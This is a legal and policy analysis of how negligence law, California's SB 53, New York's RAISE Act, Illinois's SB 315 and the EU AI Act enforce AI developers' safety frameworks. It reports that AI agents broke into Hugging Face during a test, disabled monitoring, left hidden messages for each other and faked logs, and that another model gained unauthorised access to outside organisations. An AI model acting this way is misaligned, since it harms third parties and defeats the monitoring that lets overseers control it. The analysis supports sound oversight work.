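Someone harmed by an AI company can sue it for negligence without pointing to any promise. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the harm as a result. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* warns developers and users of AI that they can be liable for negligence.

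Voluntary commitments matter at the second step, where, as Wildeford pointed out, common practice helps define reasonable care. If most leading developers test their models for help with biological weapons before release, a developer that skips the test will have trouble explaining why. This is true even if that developer never promised anything, so a pledge can affect companies that refused to sign it.

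Industry custom can also protect companies in a negligence case when the whole industry is careless, so OpenAI's point that every major lab faces the same challenge would carry some weight. Johnson notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain those models. A company that did the same could argue that it met the industry's standard.

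Judges can hold a company liable even if it followed common industry practice. The best-known American case concerns two tugboats, one of them the T.J. Hooper, that lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather reports that would have kept them in harbour. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

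A promise can create a legal duty more directly under the rule on voluntary undertakings. Someone who takes on a task to protect others may have to perform it with reasonable care if doing it badly increases the danger or if people relied on the undertaking. A claimant could argue that an AI company took on such a task when it promised to monitor its agents. This would be a new use of the rule, and few victims could show they relied on a safety framework.

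Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has also barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and whether it could have foreseen the harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on the section when it sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group argues OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

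Private claimants face other obstacles. California courts generally do not award negligence damages to strangers whose loss is purely financial. The state's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to local businesses that lost trade because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak. A hospital whose patients are harmed in an AI-driven cyberattack would be in a different position from a firm that only loses a week's sales. Causation is also difficult to prove. If a criminal uses a model to build a weapon, the victims would have to show that the test the developer skipped would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have acted on it.

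### Late enforcement and the reward for silence

Most of these routes lead to court only after something has gone wrong. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment could be years away. That delay may be tolerable for a break-in that exposed five datasets, but suing afterwards would be little use against the severe harms that the safety frameworks are meant to prevent, some of which no company could pay for.

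In principle, deception law can apply before a model hurts anyone. A false claim about testing is a violation as soon as the company makes it, even if no harm follows, and a California court can also forbid a practice that a company is only proposing. But enforcement requires someone to know that the claim is false. In the OpenAI case, the state began asking questions because another company noticed that the agents had attacked it.

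Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model, then misses one, while its rival promises nothing and tests nothing. The first developer is more exposed to a deception claim, even though it was more careful. Digital Compliance Bureau advises companies to assume that a regulator could check their public descriptions of safety controls against internal records. A company that finds a mismatch can improve the controls or tone down the description, and toning down the description is usually cheaper.

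The case may also discourage companies from disclosing safety problems. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and on its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state had every reason to use this material, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed and may wonder whether to publish similar findings.

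A company can be liable for negligence or nuisance without having promised anything, so silence does not protect it in quite the same way as under consumer protection law. But both claims depend on harm or a threat to the public, and the standard of reasonable care may fall if the leading companies all weaken their policies together. Mistral and Zhipu never published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, so a consumer protection lawyer has very little to use against them. A statute that requires every large developer to publish a framework and follow it would remove the advantage of staying silent.

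## How do US state laws bind a company to its own safety framework?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. Each company writes its own standard and the state can penalise it for falling short, but none of the three states sets a safety standard that every model must meet. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

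SB 1047 was an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut their models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

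He then convened a working group, which published a report in June 2025, and SB 53 follows that report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

### Whom SB 53 covers

The final text of *SB 53*, as reproduced by the bill tracker GovBuddy, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer", and has to publish a framework, only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

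These tests are easy to apply, but they measure danger only roughly. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A developer that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. A company with a very capable model but little revenue is also exempt from most of the duties.

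Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and would have set the revenue test at $100 million.

### How the company's own rules become law

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches:

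1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing those tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
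8. identifying and responding to serious incidents;
9. making sure its staff carry out these procedures;
10. managing risks from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

SB 53 makes a company's safety framework binding mainly by requiring the company to "comply with" it. If a framework said, for example, "We will test each model before release," skipping the test would itself be a violation, and the attorney general would not have to prove that the company misled anyone.

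The framework must deal with "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. The company chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards for these risks.

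Under SB 53, a company can also change its commitments. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The deadline appears to run from the change, so a company could weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker rule and explain itself a few weeks later. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, since Anthropic published its reasons.

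### What companies must disclose

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions.

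A company does not need a transparency report for models it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier draft of the bill would have made such assessments public.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but from January 2027 the office will publish anonymised information about them each year.

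SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception makes it more lenient than California's Unfair Competition Law, which also covers unintentional deception.

#### Whistleblowers

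SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect developers, so the state depends heavily on what companies and their employees tell it. Developers may not prevent covered employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

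The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that such late amendments had weakened the bill. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations, so it may be less help to an engineer who sees something dangerous but legal.

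#### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, makes a forbidden false statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. It is doubtful that $1 million can deter a company of OpenAI's size.

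The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents. It also does not provide for an injunction. The attorney general may be able to use the Unfair Competition Law to take action against smaller developers and to seek injunctions.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety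 law* that the group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and pointed to the safety report it had released with the model. In that report, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

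Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false statements but none for failing to comply with a framework. If a court thought OpenAI's framework plainly required the safeguards, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it misread the framework honestly, though the court might set a lower penalty.

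If the clarification in the safety report changed what the framework required, OpenAI had arguably made a material modification and needed to publish a revised framework with a justification. Otherwise, the original wording must already have had the meaning that OpenAI gave it.

None of this proves a violation, because strong benchmark results do not show whether a model has the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, and a watchdog's reading of a framework has no special authority. Only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, can take the question to court. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it has announced no case over the release.

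### The gap the Hugging Face attack exposed

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The reason lies in the four kinds of critical safety incident:

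| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or bodily injury | The agents attacked another company's systems, and there were no reports of injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The reported damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
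| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably similar |

The fourth definition does not require an injury. METR later found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The definition excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, but the agents were taking a cybersecurity test meant to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI should have reported the attack, if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that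 legislators did not mean SB 53 to cover every security incident at an AI company.

The gap was partly deliberate. Legislators had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, in order to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This spares companies from reporting trivial failures, but it also excludes near misses, which could warn the state before anyone is hurt. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

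SB 53 still required OpenAI's framework to cover internal use, including the risk of models circumventing oversight. If OpenAI promised particular precautions for internal use and did not take them, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the attack was not reportable. The suit he filed in November appears from its caption to rest on older laws.

Because OpenAI had no duty to report, the public depended for information on the company and the investigators it chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with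 SB 53.

#### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It had not supported the bill until after Newsom signed it. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

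This definition would fit the Hugging Face attack well, but it would fit less well if a model deceived its developer or escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's data.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, thought the new duties might be necessary but warned that they could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find compliance harder to afford (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the new duties only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold.

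The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed. On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety rules gives them a reason to write rules they are unlikely to break. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as setting a low floor, under which a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, is honest about it and changes it as needed. After the Codex dispute, a cautious lawyer might advise a client to qualify every promised safeguard, much as xAI already does.

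Consumer protection law creates a similar incentive, but SB 53 at least requires a large developer to publish a framework covering all ten topics. Failing to publish a "compliant document" is a violation, so a developer whose framework omitted internal use, for example, would break the law whatever else it promised.

The minimum is still low, because the law lists ten topics that a framework must address without setting standards for them. A company could perhaps meet the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. No California agency can issue detailed rules on what a framework must contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the level of detail among the choices California must make as it implements SB 53.

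They also defend the flexible approach, arguing that companies have much of the technical expertise and that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices, and legislators can use the results as evidence for later laws. On this view even a poor framework is useful, because legislators can learn from it what to require. The argument is reasonable for a first law, but it depends on legislators passing a second one in time.

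Publication may also discourage vagueness. Researchers can compare frameworks, as METR and the Future of Life Institute do, and a customer or journalist can ask why one company promises less than another. This pressure has limits. xAI's framework, for example, was already public when the institute gave the company an F.

#### Separate legal and voluntary documents

Companies can also limit their exposure by keeping their legal commitments separate from more ambitious ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

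There is a good case for letting a company write one document for the regulator and keep a separate one that it considers voluntary. The company may be more willing to set ambitious goals if missing one does not break the law, and the regulator gets a document written for the purpose. But the company can then keep its strictest promises in the document it considers voluntary, where they would be about as easy to abandon as before.

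Anthropic's separation of its Responsible Scaling Policy from the framework it designated under the law may not hold up in court. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy arguably fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only one framework and that it has designated one. No court has ruled on this. The ban on false statements applies either way, so a company cannot claim to be following a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk when it knows it isn't.

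### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is much closer to SB 53 and requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains.

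The main difference is that New York will have a specialised regulator. The law gives rulemaking authority to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. If that authority is broad enough, the office might be able to tell companies, without new legislation, that a vague framework is not enough.

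Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act uses the same basic template and adds duties on internal whistleblower reporting. OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
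|---|---|---|---|
| Final version signed | September 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties later |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main state body besides the attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
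| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |

New York caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois sets a separate maximum for repeat violations. Like California, it shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

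#### Illinois's mandatory audits

Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An early version of California's SB 53 required similar audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law's safety framework requirement also takes effect in 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

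The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended. Suppose a company's framework promises that staff will monitor every experiment with a dangerous model. If they fail to do so, outsiders may not find out under SB 53 unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. An auditor with access to staff and records could discover the failure during a routine check.

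Audits are less useful when a company's promises are vague. An auditor can confirm that the company did what its framework required, but if the framework required very little, the company can pass by doing very little. The auditor might still embarrass the company by reporting that a rule was too unclear to check. But the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

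Another problem is deciding who is qualified to audit AI developers. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The laws do not require anyone to undergo an audit, and the registry need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Illinois developers will need auditors a year earlier.

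AB 1 would go further by placing third-party auditors inside major AI companies. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the new bills, Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1 because he thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start, though he also thinks the bill has technical problems that need fixing.

Another bill, SB 27, would set limits in law instead of letting companies choose their own. It would cap the computing power that developers can devote to AI research and require minimum spending on safety and security, and the government would decide how the limits change over time. State Senator Josh Becker presented it with Bonta on 7 December, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

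## How does the European Union give a voluntary code legal force?

The European Union's AI Act imposes broad duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one accepted way of meeting them. A company may refuse to sign the code, or sign it and later withdraw, but the duties still apply to it unless it leaves the European market. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

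### The duties in the Act

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Under Article 53, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
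- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material it used for training.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and there is no revenue test. The Commission can also designate other models, for example because they have a great many users. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

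- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay";
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

The EU's rules also cover a wider range of harms than the American state laws. CSIS notes that they extend to large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm, while the state laws concentrate on disasters above a set threshold of casualties or damage.

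Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. In October 2026 Meta claimed that its new Muse Wonder model matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, and Constantin (2026) thought this choice would determine the company's duties under the Act (*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If the model is as capable as Meta claims, publishing the weights probably won't make much difference, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

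These duties apply even to a company that has promised nothing about safety. It must still test its most powerful models, so it gains much less from silence than it would under American consumer protection law. But lawyers could argue for years over each of the terms "adequate", "state of the art" and "undue delay", and the code supplies the detail that these terms lack.

### What the code adds

According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments took part. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright help companies comply with Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55, which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

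Much of the safety chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks. A signatory writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, it also submits a report explaining the risks and why it considers them acceptable, and it must normally bring in independent evaluators. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days. If it cannot conclude that the risks are acceptable, it must not proceed. This last requirement is close to what companies promised "in the extreme" at Seoul, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois have no similar requirement.

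As at Seoul, signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. But under the code, they must justify those choices to a regulator that can reject them.

#### What a company gains by signing

A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and will trust them more because they are open about their measures. They should therefore face less paperwork and fewer surprises.

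Article 53 lets companies rely on the code only until there is a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Companies that follow such a standard are legally presumed to have complied, unlike those that follow only the code.

A company that refuses to sign the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code and accounting for the gaps. Even a company that rejects the code may therefore have to measure itself against it. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

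Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount of a fine, but does not specify how. Presumably a company that had kept most of its commitments would pay less. One that had signed the code and ignored it might pay more, since it could hardly claim not to have known what the regulator expected.

To penalise a signatory, the Commission has to show that the company infringed the Act. Breaking the code is not enough, and the Commission accepts that the code adds no obligations of its own. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and when the AI Office updates the code, companies choose whether to sign the new version. Anthropic could therefore leave the code about as easily as it dropped its promise to pause, but it would then have to persuade the Commission that its own methods were adequate.

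The Commission could strengthen the code's status by formally approving it under Article 56, which would give it "general validity" throughout the EU. So far the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed only that the code is an adequate voluntary tool.

#### Who signed

By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. That is down from 26 in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), but the large developers have stayed.

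xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Mistral signed everything, although it never published the framework it promised at Seoul. If it provides a model with systemic risk, it now owes the AI Office a framework.

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission denies this. None of the leading Chinese developers is listed as a signatory either. The Act still applies to all of these companies if they offer models in Europe.

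### From a question to a fine

The AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An enforcement case against the provider of a general-purpose model could go through six steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission asks for the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The company is responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers supplied it.
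2. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before it requests information, seeks access to a model or asks for changes.
3. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model and its source code.
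4. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies if it withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.
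6. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission does not have to take every step. For example, it can fine a company for negligence without evaluating a model. The percentage limit on fines is the higher of the two once a company's turnover passes €500 million.

The dialogue is the most direct way to make a voluntary commitment legally binding. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This arrangement resembles an American consent order. A company that later ignored its commitment would probably face a fine for failing to comply with a measure under Article 93, though Article 101 does not mention that situation separately.

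The safety duties are, oddly, harder to enforce under Article 93 than the duty to keep documentation. The article expressly lets the Commission request compliance with Article 53, which covers documentation, and Article 54, which requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", although it can still fine a company for breaching the safety duties.

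Companies also have more time, until August 2027, to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### The first test

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 led to the first known use of these powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

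Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the requests in two speeches in October, and did not name the companies in the second. On 9 October she told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

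The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer may matter legally, because Article 55 is about systemic risks "at Union level".

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay until January. It had not opened them as of 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The case was therefore still at the first of the six steps about five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

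### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during tests. Two provisions strongly support the companies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, and Article 3(63) leaves models in research or development out of the definition of a general-purpose model until they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, notes that an unreleased research model therefore falls outside both the definition and the Act's scope.

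In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters considers the attack the most consequential AI security incident to date but thinks OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under the Act. The companies could also argue that regulators should not fine them under a rule whose meaning was unclear when they acted.

The Commission's best argument that these duties apply before release is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt, and European courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives each provision some effect. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, also supports this reading because it excludes some models that a company uses purely internally,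 but not models with systemic risk. The incidents add a practical reason, since a duty that began only on release would come too late to prevent such an attack.

The companies can reasonably answer that a developer could assess risks from development before release, without the Act governing every experiment leading up to it. For example, a developer might accidentally train a hidden flaw into a model that becomes dangerous only when customers use it. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

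Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies to models that companies deploy internally, unless the companies developed and deployed them solely for scientific research and development, though it acknowledges that the question is open. Its argument is strongest for a model that does ordinary work inside a company, such as writing code for products, and weaker for OpenAI's agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in "real-world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an escape from a supposedly isolated environment.

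The exemption may also depend on when each model went on sale, because it covers work on a model before release. A company testing a model already on the European market could not rely on it. If the Anthropic model was on sale in Europe at the time, Anthropic would have a harder case than OpenAI, whose models were experimental.

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is probably the European Commission's most promising approach, because the companies seem to have the better argument about incident reporting but would find it harder to argue against the duty to assess risks from development, particularly for a model they later released. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the rules for general-purpose models, but only the Court of Justice can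 interpret those rules authoritatively.

OpenAI might also have a defence based on timing. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission might have to rely on failures that continued into August or later. If OpenAI gave a misleading answer to the Commission's questions in the autumn, that would be a separate violation, and probably a much easier one to prove.

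### Can the AI Office do the job?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Virkkunen gave these figures in a 2026 parliamentary reply, after a Polish member asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Most of the safety unit's staff have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity.

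The smaller figure is more relevant, because the AI Office has many tasks besides frontier safety. If a dozen companies provide models with systemic risk, a unit of 40 has three or four people for each. They must read the company's framework and model reports, follow up incidents and perhaps test a model, while the company may have hundreds of engineers and lawyers preparing answers.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to help the office, which also has support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. Professor Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, has joined the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office also has tools for receiving reports in confidence, which may matter as much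 as any expert because an employee can point to an experiment that a company left out of its documents.

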